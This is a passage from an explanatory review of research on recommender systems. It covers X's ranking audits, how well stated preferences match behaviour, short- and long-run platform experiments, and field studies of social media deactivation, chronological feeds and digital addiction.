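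A real platform might avoid this side effect. The algorithm chose about half of the available tweets for their engagement, so a participant who would have welcomed a civil post from the other side may never have seen one. The researchers also broke ties at random, and ties are common with only three possible scores. When they instead broke ties in favour of the less hostile tweet, hostility fell sharply and the feed no longer leaned further towards the reader's own side.

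In another way, the simulation was easier than real ranking because it used participants' actual answers rather than the weak predictions that platform staff described to Cunningham and colleagues.

### X's ranking since the audit

X has rebuilt its system since then. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced how the code that X published in 2023 changed in its 2025 release. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of authors with a paid blue checkmark by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. By 2025 these boosts were either gone or in code that no longer ran, though the ranking model still received the author's verification status as an input. X had also added labels from its language model, Grok, for categories such as spam and low quality, but had not published how Grok assigns them. The 2025 code listed 30 weights for predicted actions, all with a default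 of zero, so outsiders could see which actions X predicted but not which ones it rewarded. In January 2026, according to PPC Land, X replaced its hand-made ranking features with a Grok-based model that learns from each user's past engagement.

The system still ranks by predicted engagement, so the audit remains relevant, but its effects may now be larger or smaller.

A later audit suggests the gap still existed in autumn 2024. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, collected the feeds of 715 American users and asked them about their values instead of about individual posts. They used a standard list of 19 values, such as tradition, caring and the preservation of nature, and a language model labelled the values expressed in each post. They then correlated how much each participant cared about each value with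 how strongly the algorithm promoted posts expressing it. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical, and −1 would mean one was the reverse of the other.

The accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the correlation between their values and what the algorithm promoted from those accounts was −0.15. It was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, though the Republican figure was slightly positive in a replication. The negative correlations are weak, but strangers' posts can't explain them because the analysis covered only accounts the participants followed.

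Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. The posts that participants liked or reposted fitted their values fairly well (correlations between 0.22 and 0.41), but the posts they replied to did not (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). People often reply to argue, and X gives replies more weight than likes, up to 27 times as much in 2023 and ten times as much in the August 2026 weights. If this explanation is right, X could close part of the gap by giving replies less weight while still ranking posts by engagement. But replies made up only 6.8% of engagement events, the data on individual behaviour came from just 149 people, and the researchers call for an experiment to test the idea.

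Other studies of X have measured what the feed shows or does, but not whether users want it. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (Grabowicz, 2025) examined posts by 436 German politicians and found that the default feed showed more from the far-right AfD than from any other party. Engagement seemed to explain part of the difference, and unknown factors related to party seemed to explain the rest. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 field experiment in which switching the algorithm on raised engagement and shifted some policy views, but had no significant effect on well-being. So even if a feed shows people posts they don't want, the harm to their well-being may be too small to detect.

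### Regret and disappointment after a click

Someone can want to see every clip in a feed and still regret the hour they spent on it. Questions about single tweets miss this, so some researchers ask about whole sessions. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) reports interviews about social media sessions that people regretted. Some participants noticed they were staying longer than they had meant to but carried on. One of them wanted not to lose control of her time to technology, but described losing it every morning. Others realised only afterwards how much time had passed.

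People who lose track of time resemble the impulsive self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. People who notice and still can't stop fit the model less well, because in it a user who stops to think can leave. A survey question asked during a session would identify people who know they are overstaying but miss those who will realise later.

Interviews can describe regret but can't show how common it is. In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran two surveys about a more ordinary disappointment, opening a recommended item and finding it uninteresting. They recruited through CSDN, a large Chinese site for software developers, and received 5,556 and 2,879 valid responses. They use "hesitation" for being unsure whether an item is interesting and "tolerance" for carrying on with an unwanted item. A platform may log both as successes because the user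 clicked or watched.

In the surveys, 94% of respondents said they had at some time hesitated over a recommendation. When they spent a long time on an item and then realised they were not interested, 59% said they felt frustrated, annoyed or that they had wasted their time. Seventy percent said they would stop using the platform if such experiences kept happening. Respondents also agreed that some apparent signs of interest are misleading, with 90% saying that opening a product page and doing nothing more implies a lack of real interest, and 88% saying the same of skimming a video or speeding through it.

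These percentages probably overstate the problem. Almost anyone can remember hesitating once, and none of the questions measures how often people have these experiences. People also tend to agree with statements in yes-or-no surveys. The question about wasted time describes a waste of time before asking whether it feels like one, though about four in ten still said no. A shopper who opens a product page, sees the price and leaves may also have learned something useful.

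Zou and colleagues recognise that people who answer that they would leave may stay, so they also looked at usage data from the shopping site Taobao and the video app Kuaishou. Users who showed more signs of tolerance were less active. This does not show that disappointment drives people away, because users who are already losing interest may both skim more and visit less. In a live test on a video platform, the team stopped treating these signs as ordinary interest, and next-day retention rose by up to 0.67%. The result supports the view that a click with no follow-up is a poor indicator of interest, but does not show that users benefited.

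### Errors in what people report

All these studies assume that people know what they want and will say so. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, tested how well people understand their own choices. They showed 50 professionals pairs of hypothetical emails and asked which one they would rather have an AI draft a reply to. The 16 emails differed in whether they were urgent, took much effort to answer, came from an important sender or made a routine request. Each participant made 15 choices, 750 in all, and then ranked the four factors by importance.

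Participants ranked urgency first, but it did not predict their choices at all. Effort did, with a correlation of 0.597. A simple rule that weighted the four factors by participants' rankings predicted their choices correctly 57.7% of the time, compared with 58.9% for a rule that weighted the factors equally and 61.3% for one based on their actual choices.

The mismatch is smaller than these results suggest. On average, participants ranked urgency (2.06) and effort (2.18) almost equally, but the rule based on rankings gave urgency 40% of the weight and effort 30%. The researchers also took the weights for the best rule from the participants' choices, and even with that advantage it beat equal weighting by only 2.4 percentage points. With only 16 emails, the correlations can't rule out a moderate effect of urgency.

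The study gives some evidence that people misjudge their reasons for wanting help, but someone can know that they want help with a particular email and be wrong about why. The finding therefore casts more doubt on settings pages, which ask people in general terms when they want help, than on the Twitter audit, which showed them a specific tweet. Lai and colleagues conclude that assistants should learn from behaviour, such as which suggestions users accept. But accepting a suggestion is also a sign of approval, and the experiment does not show that users benefit more from the suggestions they accept. Participants received no drafts, so the researchers could not measure whether AI help would have been more useful for the emails that participants chose.

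Lai and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arises because urgent emails are stressful and so easier to remember, and because wanting help with a deadline sounds more professional than wanting to avoid hard work. The second reason, known as social desirability bias, could also affect the Twitter audit. Some participants may enjoy insults aimed at the other party but be reluctant to say so, in which case the audit exaggerated the gap for political tweets. Researchers could check this by giving people a feed built from their answers and asking some weeks later whether they wanted to keep it.

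*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) warns that people may also answer strategically, misrepresenting their views to get better recommendations. Cen and colleagues' music-player experiment showed that people click strategically too. The Knight-Georgetown Institute points out that surveys usually reach only a small share of users, and that only a fraction use the controls platforms offer. Those who do may want different things from everyone else.

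The timing of a question also affects the answers. When participants in the email study explained each choice on the spot, they mentioned urgency in 20.3% of their answers. In reflections at the end, 66% mentioned it. Lai and colleagues see this as a sign that people reconstruct their reasons from memory. However, the later answers covered an average of 2.8 themes, up from 1.03 in the earlier ones. Urgency rose only from about 20% to 24% of all themes mentioned, so most of the increase came from fuller answers. Waiting can also make an answer more accurate, as it would have for the 8K shopper.

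Survey answers, like clicks, are a proxy for what benefits users. They are useful because they tend to be wrong for different reasons than clicks are. People who keep choosing something they say they don't want may be giving in to temptation, or they may be embarrassed to admit they like it. Researchers need to measure an outcome, such as sleep or exam marks, to find out how the choice affects them.

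### Who decides what counts as benefit?

Better surveys would not settle what a recommender system should aim for. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that the field has no coherent answer. They object to the usual account, which holds that these systems benefit people by working out what they prefer and providing it. In their view, researchers have not explained how choice, preference and welfare are related, and rely on old economic theories that behavioural science and philosophy have since undermined.

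The usual account depends on the assumptions that people's choices show what they prefer and that getting what they prefer makes them better off. The person who opens a video app every night but wants to stop is a counterexample to the first assumption. The 8K shopper, who preferred the product only because of a false belief, is a counterexample to the second.

Uğurel and Yabe observe that most evaluations of recommender systems still rely on revealed preference, treating behaviour as the ground truth for satisfaction. There are good reasons to take choices seriously. People spend time or money on their choices but almost nothing on a survey answer, and respondents may say what they think the researcher wants to hear. Data on choices are also available for every user. And adults are entitled to spend an evening on silly videos without justifying it.

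But choices depend on how a platform presents the options. Before their experiment, Gauthier and colleagues found that 76% of participants were using X's algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The algorithmic feed was the default, so its larger share isn't strong evidence that users preferred it.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute argues for relying on stated preferences, and considers users' own settings and controls the best evidence of what they want in the long run. Where there are none, it suggests using the accounts they follow, surveys, or predictions based on these. It holds that engagement alone is never enough. Epstein and colleagues found a match between people's values and the accounts they follow, which supports using those accounts as evidence. However, algorithms also influence whom people follow. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, the algorithmic feed led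 users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following those activists after switching the feed off.

A third view is that benefit should not depend on preferences at all. *From Engagement to Empowerment* (2026) recommends the capability approach, which judges how well people's lives are going by what they are able to do and be. By this standard, a job site succeeds if it helps its users get better work, whether or not they enjoy browsing. This protects people who have learned to expect little. Someone who has only ever seen adverts for badly paid jobs may click on them and report being satisfied. But somebody has to decide which abilities matter, and people have different priorities. For example, a student may knowingly accept a lower mark in exchange for a term of late nights with friends.

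Critics call a platform paternalistic when it overrides users' choices in order to benefit them. One common reply is that no ranking is neutral, since a designer who ranks by clicks has also decided what counts as success. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* similarly argues that designers must still make value judgements when they combine users' preferences by something like a vote. This reply is correct, but it doesn't fully answer the critics, because some value judgements interfere with people's choices more than others.

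The charge of paternalism is easier to answer when people have asked for the restriction. A host who moves the potato chips at a guest's request is not being paternalistic, and neither is a platform that enforces a time limit its user has set, as long as the user can change it. The same defence can apply to objective standards when people sign up for a particular goal. Students who choose a tutor to help them pass an exam have accepted marks as the measure of success, so the tutor can refuse to give them the answers without imposing its own values. People who open a general social feed have not agreed to such a goal, so the charge is harder to answer there.

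The simulated Twitter feed is a difficult case for anyone who thinks users should have the final say. Participants asked for fewer tweets from the other side, so a platform that follows stated preferences should show them fewer. A platform could justify showing them more only by arguing that other people's interests also count, or that hearing from opponents is good for users even if they don't want it.

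## Experiments run inside platforms: short-run and long-run effects

Platforms measure how users respond to a change by running A/B tests, in which they randomly give some users a changed version of the product and compare their behaviour with everyone else's. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with experts from 15 platforms and four universities. It reports that platforms with more than ten million monthly users each run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and some run more than 100,000. Most experiments last two weeks or less.

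The companies care about much longer periods. Cunningham (2023) writes in *Ranking by Engagement* that their leaders value long-run retention most, usually measured by daily active users, and would give up a good deal of engagement to get it. Teams often receive targets for short-term engagement anyway, mainly because it is easier to measure. A short test can therefore mislead a company about retention, whether or not continued use is good for anyone.

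### Why a short test can mislead

Users respond partly to the novelty of any change. When Pinterest, an image-sharing site, tested badges, daily active users rose by 7% at first, but the gain shrank to 2.5% over a test of more than a year. The experts at the workshop agreed that such novelty effects are common and usually change the size of a result, not its sign. They disagreed about how often this changes a company's decision. One platform ignores the first few days of data.

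Users can also take time to notice that a service has become worse. Sigerson and colleagues describe an experiment in which the search engine Bing deliberately made its results less relevant for some users. These users put more effort into refining their searches to complete the same task, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. A team that counted searches in the first week could have mistaken the extra effort for enthusiasm. Cunningham compares ranking by engagement to selling apples only by their looks, which would fill the shops with beautiful apples that shoppers would find bland only after a few bites.

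A third problem is that users leave at different rates. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) models a platform that people continually join and leave, and proves that a change can reduce departures during a test yet permanently shrink the user base. Suppose 100 loyal users and 100 casual users join every month, while 10% of loyal users and 50% of casual users leave, so the platform has settled at 1,000 loyal and 200 casual users. A new algorithm suits loyal users slightly worse and casual users better, which changes their monthly departure rates to 11% and 40%, respectively. Departures fall from 200 to 190 in the first month, but the platform eventually settles at about 909 loyal and 250 casual users, 41 fewer in total.

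| Months after the change | Loyal users | Casual users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 |
| 1 | 990 | 220 | 1,210 |
| 3 | 973 | 239 | 1,212 |
| 6 | 954 | 248 | 1,202 |
| 7 | 949 | 249 | 1,198 |
| Eventually | 909 | 250 | 1,159 |

In the first month 190 people leave instead of 200, so the change looks like an improvement. The total stays above its starting point for six months, then falls below it and stays there. The gain among casual users comes quickly because they turn over quickly, while the loss among loyal users, a much larger group, builds up slowly. A platform that recorded departures separately for each group could calculate after one month that the total would eventually settle at about 1,159 (100/0.11 + 100/0.40). Ma likewise suggests dividing users by how readily they leave, which works only if the platform can tell the groups apart.

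Finally, if a change alters what people watch, the recommender trains on the new behaviour and alters the feed again, perhaps after the test has ended. Platforms also tend to train shared models on data from both the changed and unchanged groups, so part of the effect can reach the unchanged group and make the difference between the two look too small.

### Holdout groups and slow effects

Platforms use holdout groups to catch these slower effects. At the workshop, experts said that on social media the effect of a ranking change on daily active users has a half-life of around a month, meaning that it takes about a month to reach half its eventual size. If the effect grows along a smooth exponential curve, then

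share of the eventual effect after *t* days = 1 − 2^(−*t*/30)

| Length of test | Share of the eventual effect |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 15% |
| 2 weeks | 28% |
| 1 month | 50% |
| 3 months | 88% |
| 6 months | 98% |

A small effect is also harder to distinguish from chance. Other things being equal, the number of users a test needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a two-week test would need about 13 times as many users as one that measured the whole effect.

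A result reverses sign over time only when a fast effect and a slow one work in opposite directions, so a long half-life alone isn't enough. Suppose that demoting clickbait immediately reduces use of a platform by 0.7%, because people see fewer things they would have clicked on, but slowly adds 1% as they come to trust the feed. If the slow effect has a half-life of a month, the net effect is −0.42% after two weeks, zero after about 52 days and +0.18% after three months. A company that decides after two weeks will reject a change that would have increased use.

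Experiments with chronological feeds give some evidence that effects build slowly. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 Facebook experiment with a partly chronological feed, in which time spent fell by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. In a 2020 experiment, a similar change reduced time spent by an average of 20% over three months. The two feeds differed, so the rate of decline can't be calculated from these figures. Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed from 2016, and a 2022 paper reported that they saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users.

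These results also complicate the case against ranking by engagement. Cunningham estimates that it typically raises daily active users by 1–9% and time spent by 10–99% over the long run. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a feed made only of hooks should eventually drive people away, so the increase in active users suggests that ranked feeds also give people something they want, unless they keep coming back out of habit.

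Holdouts take a lot of resources to maintain, so companies reserve them for important changes. Teams also tend to stop ordinary tests early when the effect is very large in either direction, which leaves an unrepresentative set of long experiments. Many holdouts compare an old product with one that engineers keep updating, so the result can't be attributed to any single change.

### Reversals at YouTube and Facebook

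YouTube provides one of the clearest public examples of an effect that reversed over time. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the company ranked "trashy" and tabloid-like videos lower. After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5%, but by three months it had recovered and overtaken that of the holdout group. YouTube had seen a similar pattern in 2012, when it added watch time to a ranking system that had used only clicks. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run.

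Facebook ran a comparable test in the opposite direction, giving a random group of users a feed with fewer of the quality terms that the ranking formula normally included. Removing the terms against clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show adverts, had the biggest effect. After a month, the group was more active than other users by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active. Results were published for only those two times, so outsiders can't tell when the effect reversed, but a test of ordinary length would have made the feed with more clickbait look better.

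Facebook also tried sending some users only the notifications most relevant to them. Sigerson and colleagues report that these users spent less time on the platform than the comparison group at first, but more after a year. Meta, which owns Facebook, published an account of the test in 2022 and credited the approach in the title with raising "both user satisfaction and app usage". A plausible reason for the delay is that sending fewer notifications immediately reduces prompts to open the app, while users need time to learn that the remaining ones are worth opening.

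Meta's work on Instagram provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Meta (2022) describes a model that estimates how much a notification will change what a person does, instead of how likely the person is to click on it. Instagram then sent far fewer notifications with no decline in engagement. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) reports that demoting repetitive notifications cut their number and raised the click-through rate. A higher rate is weak evidence of improvement, because it can rise without any extra clicks. If someone clicks on two notifications out of ten and the platform stops sending five of those they ignore, the rate doubles from 20% to 40%.

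### How common are reversals?

The experts at the workshop thought reversals were rare but overrepresented in published accounts because they make good stories. In 2012, Microsoft researchers reported that they could not find an experiment in which a statistically significant result had later become significant in the opposite direction. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) checked this more systematically in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, with 200 Netflix tests that compared 1,098 versions of the product. They used the first 14 days of data to predict the effect at day 63. The predictions led to the same statistical conclusion as the actual results about 95% of the time.

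That figure makes the early data look more reliable than they are, because most changes to a mature product do very little. The early data could have missed up to 35% of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the 63-day results. For example, if 100 of 1,000 changes are real improvements, a method that misses 35 of them and wrongly approves 15 others still agrees with the long test on 950 of the 1,000. Even the 63-day tests lasted only about two half-lives by the estimate for social media, so they could not have detected a reversal as slow as Facebook's may have been.

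Reversals seem to be concentrated where approval and later value are most likely to conflict. The cases Sigerson and colleagues list are changes to content quality or relevance, pressure on players to spend more in games, and some price tests. But many of a platform's thousands of experiments test things like layout, which may not lead to any later disappointment for users. So a low overall rate of reversals doesn't mean that two weeks is long enough to judge clickbait.

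### The sleep-reminder experiment

Users of YouTube and Facebook most likely learned about the feed slowly, but Luo and colleagues argue that in the sleep-reminder experiment the feed adapted to its users. The campaign ran for eight days in spring 2022 on a Chinese platform with more than 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded the reminder clips, each under 30 seconds long. For a random 10% of users, the platform raised the clips' ranking scores late at night, and stopped doing so for each user once a clip had appeared. This was a tiny change to the feed, since users see about 400 videos a day.

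The researchers analysed 200,000 users, half of them from the treated group. About 18% of the treated users and 2% of the others received a clip. The rises of 14.75% in late-night use and 2.18% in total use are averages over the whole treated group, including those who never received one. The researchers estimate that late-night use rose by 93% among people who received a clip only because of the boost. In the eighth week after the campaign, late-night use in the treated group was still 3.6% higher. Total use stayed almost 1% higher for six weeks, after which the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

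The proposed mechanism begins with a mistake that the system can't easily correct. If the recommender underestimates someone's interest in celebrities, it shows them few celebrity videos and so gets little evidence that it is wrong. Changing the feed has a cost, so the model assumes that the platform does it only when its estimate has moved far enough. Suppose a user's interest is really 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, the system's estimate is 0.2, and the feed changes only if the estimate moves by more than 0.1. The new estimate is

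new estimate = (1 − ω) × old estimate + ω × real interest

where ω is the weight that the system gives to new evidence. Routine viewing is uninformative, so ω might be 0.1. The estimate then rises only to 0.24 and nothing happens. If the boosted clip provides enough evidence to raise ω to 0.5, the estimate rises to 0.4 and the feed changes. It stays changed after the campaign because the system has kept what it learned.

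Several results fit this account. The treated users' feeds shifted towards games and anime and away from books and cars, and the categories that usually went with celebrity content tended to gain most. Viewing of live streams, which the boosted feed did not control, hardly changed, and nor did the behaviour of people who never opened the app at night during the campaign.

Other results give less support to the idea that the system had mainly discovered a taste for celebrities. Celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations rose by only 1.5% during the campaign and 0.6% afterwards, while the share of games rose by almost 4% in both periods. Luo and colleagues also report that the shift towards celebrity content was largest among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of it, about whom the system had most to learn, but the differences between groups are too small to rule out chance.

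Habit is another possible explanation. The clips may have kept some people up for a night or two, and those people may then have kept staying up late. If people watch more games and anime at 2 a.m. than at noon, the mix of videos would change even if the recommender had learned nothing new. Luo and colleagues reply that habit would repeat old viewing patterns instead of reshaping the feed, but this is less convincing if the habit itself was new. The platform could tell the explanations apart by repeating the campaign and keeping users' responses to the clips out of the training data. If late-night use stayed high for weeks, retraining on those responses could not be the cause.

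Whichever explanation is right, the random assignment gives strong evidence that a campaign to reduce late-night use increased it. The campaign may have worked as intended for users who had not been on the app at night in the week before it began. Among them, late-night use was about 2% lower in the treated group, though this could easily be chance. The researchers did not measure how long anyone slept.

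### Pinterest's search for early signs of return

Since companies can't wait months for every result, they look for early behaviour that predicts whether people will return. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest did this in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*. They studied people who had used the site on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, and looked for behaviour on a given day that preceded at least three active days in each of the next two weeks. About 4% of these infrequent users became that active.

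The team began with 174 measures of behaviour and combined them into roughly a thousand. It then compared two ways of adjusting them. The first ranked each day's activity against the same user's past days. The second divided the number of actions by the number of images shown, then subtracted the user's typical rate over the previous two weeks. Suppose someone usually sees 100 images and clicks on 10, but one day sees 300 and clicks on 24. The number of clicks is unusually high, but the click rate has fallen from 0.10 to 0.08.

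With the first adjustment method, clicks, light engagement with many topics, and use of many parts of the site predicted that people would be more likely to return, but with the second they predicted that people would be less likely to. Saving images, exploring from one image to related ones, and engaging deeply with several topics predicted a return with both methods. The signals that reversed had apparently reflected how much people happened to browse that day. A platform that rewarded raw clicks could therefore encourage aimless browsing that makes people less likely to come back.

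However, these are correlations. The team also found that people return two to three hours sooner after longer sessions, but someone with a free weekend may both browse for longer and come back sooner, whatever the site recommends. Even a good predictor can fail once a team starts to target it. At the workshop, one expert imagined a team that finds engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60, and so sends everyone a notification every seven days. The notifications would raise engagement on day 7 even if they didn't increase long-term interest.

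Pinterest therefore tested its new signals in live experiments, mostly for three to four weeks. Rewarding recommendations that led to deeper sessions raised weekly active users by about 0.1%. Another change penalised images that people opened for less than a second and then abandoned. The first version improved the overall figures for the home feed, but longer measurement showed that engagement and retention were falling among less active users. These users often saved or clicked after looking at an image for only half a second, so the penalty had counted some of their real interest as disappointment. Pinterest then tested a threshold of half a second for less active users and one second for regular users. Total time spent rose by 0.35%, people hid and reported fewer items, and the trend in active users was positive for both groups.

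That correction illustrates why average results aren't enough. But if the one-month half-life also applies to Pinterest, even the final tests captured only about half of any effect on daily use. Most of the successes are also measured by use. Pinterest counts a session as successful if the user takes any of several actions, such as saving, searching or opening an image, none of which shows whether the recipe or the furniture turned out well.

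### When people come back for something harmful

Longer tests help platforms correct mistakes that eventually drive users away, but not harm from content that people keep coming back for. Cunningham distinguishes low-quality content, such as clickbait and spam, from "sensitive" content, such as abuse, hate speech and hyper-partisan politics. Demoting low-quality content usually improves retention, while demoting sensitive content often reduces it. Even if abusive posts harm the people who keep returning to read them, a two-year holdout would favour those posts just as a two-week test would.

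Platforms occasionally measure outcomes closer to users' benefit, such as satisfaction and well-being. Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook's 2018 change to favour content from friends and family raised the number of people who gave the highest satisfaction rating by 0.5%. But a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users who had the change and a group kept without it for six months. When Instagram tested hiding like counts, reports of unfavourable comparison with others fell by 2%, and well-being again did not measurably change. In the platforms' experience, ranking changes typically move broad measures like these by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months.

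Average effects that small can hide a larger effect on a few people, though they might also mean that ranking matters little for well-being. A 1% change across all users could be a 10% change for a tenth of them and no change for the rest. Someone with an eating disorder may respond very differently from other users to a feed full of diet videos. These tests also compare two groups of users within the same social network, so they miss harms that reach both groups, for instance when publishers make their headlines angrier to rank higher. Outside researchers have studied well-being more directly.

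The public record is also selective. YouTube's figures on trashy videos come from one of its executives, quoted in a 2017 book. The results of Facebook's quality holdout became public through leaked documents and a journalist's book. Companies have a reason to publish cases in which better content eventually increased use, since these suggest that what is good for users is also good for business. They have much less reason to publish a test in which users became happier and visited less. Longer tests may therefore lead companies to the better choice for users less often than the known reversals suggest.

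## Independent field experiments on feeds and access

Outside researchers can't alter a platform's ranking code, but they can change what individual volunteers see. They can pay some people to stop using a service or use it less, then compare them with people who carry on. This measures the effect of the whole service, including its messages, groups, adverts and ranking. To isolate the effect of the ranking, they can ask volunteers to install a browser extension that rearranges their feeds as the page loads.

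### Four weeks without Facebook

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, recruited 2,743 American Facebook users in autumn 2018 and asked how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The 61% who would accept less than $102 entered the main experiment. The researchers paid a randomly chosen group $102 each to deactivate until just after the November elections, while the others kept their accounts. More than 90% of the paid group complied, and almost everyone completed the final survey.

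Leaving Facebook freed an average of 60 minutes a day. People reported spending more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family, and less time on other social media. An index of their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, roughly enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 54th. Correlations between Facebook use and well-being, which much earlier work relied on, would have suggested a far larger effect.

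The same people spent 15% less time on news, and their score on an index of news knowledge fell by 0.19 standard deviations, about twice the size of the gain in well-being. Their views on policy became less polarised, but their feelings about the other party did not measurably change.

Most people went back to Facebook. Several weeks after the experiment, the paid group used the app about 11 minutes a day, or 22%, less than the others. After nine weeks, 5% still had deactivated accounts.

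The researchers also tested whether time away from Facebook changed how much people valued it. At the start and again at the end of week four, they asked everyone how much money they would want for deactivating in weeks five to eight, under payment rules that gave people no reason to exaggerate. The group that stayed on Facebook answered the same questions, so the researchers could subtract any change that would have happened anyway. Time away lowered the amount people asked for by up to 14%, which suggests that they had somewhat overestimated how much they would miss Facebook.

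Even so, the drop was small compared with the $100 the typical user had wanted for the first four weeks off Facebook. Yet about 80% of the people who deactivated said it had been good for them. Allcott and colleagues leave open whether the survey answers or the prices are the better measure of benefit. The two may be compatible because each participant left while their friends stayed. Someone in that position may miss invitations and want compensation, even if the whole group would be happier without Facebook.

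### A larger experiment that included Instagram

Before the 2020 presidential election, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, repeated the test with far more people. They worked with Meta, so the study was not fully independent, but the academics controlled the analysis and Meta could not block publication. They offered a random 27% of participants $150 to deactivate for six weeks and the rest $25 to deactivate for one. Because both groups deactivated, participants were less likely to report feeling better just because they knew the experiment was about quitting.

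| | Facebook, 2018 | Facebook, 2020 | Instagram, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the experiment | about 1,670 | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Time away | 4 weeks, compared with none | 6 weeks, compared with 1 | 6 weeks, compared with 1 |
| Improvement in well-being or mood (standard deviations) | 0.09 | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| Where the freed time went | Offline, by people's own reports | Mostly to other apps | Entirely to other apps |

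The Facebook result is statistically solid. The Instagram result is weaker because it no longer met the team's significance threshold after they corrected for testing 61 outcomes. Both effects are small compared with that of the average psychological treatment, which improved mood by 0.27 standard deviations in one review. The Instagram effect seemed larger among women aged 18 to 24 and the Facebook effect larger among people over 35, but the team had not planned these comparisons.

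Phone records from 2020 show that people who gave up Instagram used other apps instead, whereas the 2018 participants had reported more time offline. Seeing friends was therefore a natural explanation for the better mood in 2018, but if mood really improved in 2020, the likely reason is that Instagram made people feel worse than the apps that replaced it. A different feed might therefore do as much good as leaving.

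### Use that people would rather prevent

Many people who said that leaving Facebook was good for them still returned, which suggests that some of their use was a habit they would rather not have. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) estimated how much use fits this description. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and tracked their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They define addiction as involving both habit formation, in which use today increases the desire to use tomorrow, and self-control problems, in which people use more than they would have chosen in advance.

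To measure habit, the team paid a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that.

To measure self-control, the team gave another randomly chosen group an app for setting daily limits that they mostly couldn't override on the spot. Nobody paid them to do so, but 78% set limits that restricted their use. Over 12 weeks, the group's use fell by an average of 22 minutes a day.

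The 22 minutes are only the direct effect, because using an app less today also weakens tomorrow's habit. A rough calculation shows how much this adds. The after-effects of the payments shrank from 19 minutes to 12. If they kept shrinking at that rate, they would add up to about 52 minutes, nearly as much as the original cut of 56. A permanent direct cut of 22 minutes would therefore grow to about

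22 × (56 + 52)/56 ≈ 42 minutes a day.

Using their full model, Allcott and colleagues estimate the long-run figure at 48 minutes, or 31% of use. In their 2026 policy brief *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song still attribute about a third of social media use to addiction, based on this experiment.

The estimate assumes that the limits completely removed people's self-control problems. If they removed only part, the true share would be higher. But the volunteers may have been unusually keen to cut down, and the surveys guided them through setting their limits, so the app would probably do less for people who found it on their own. The figure also covers web browsers, which people use for much besides social media.

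These results support both explanations in the formal models of feeds. People's demand for limits fits Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which a deliberate self wants to stop but can't always do so. The lasting effect of the payments fits the theories of addiction. Nearly a third of the time that a platform would count as success may be time that users would have prevented if they could.

Participants in both groups reported losing less sleep to their phones and using them less mindlessly. Those who were paid to cut down also found it easier to concentrate. But participants' happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not measurably change.

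### Chronological feeds

In another part of the 2020 collaboration with Meta, Guess and colleagues tested ranking by replacing it with a list of the newest posts for a random group of Facebook and Instagram users. According to IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from a research institute at George Washington University, these users spent much less time on both platforms. They also saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes and their dislike of the other party did not measurably change. Other teams in the collaboration demoted posts from like-minded sources or removed reshared posts, and also found no effect on polarisation. Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, concluded that these results show the limits of changing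 feeds as a way to reduce polarisation.

Gauthier and colleagues found a reason to be careful with that conclusion. X lets users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so the team could run their experiment without the company's help by paying people to stay on a randomly assigned feed. Some of the 4,965 participants had been using the algorithmic feed and others the chronological one, which let the team study switching the algorithm on as well as off.

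Among people used to the chronological feed, seven weeks with the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations. Among people used to the algorithm, switching it off had no detectable effect on their views. One likely reason is that people still follow the accounts they added while using the algorithm. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had been switched to the algorithm would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting.

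The Meta experiments only switched the algorithm off, so their null results don't rule out that it had already affected users. However, people who had chosen X's chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Milli and colleagues add that the Meta experiments, like company tests, don't measure any effect of ranking on what people post.

### Moving hostile posts down

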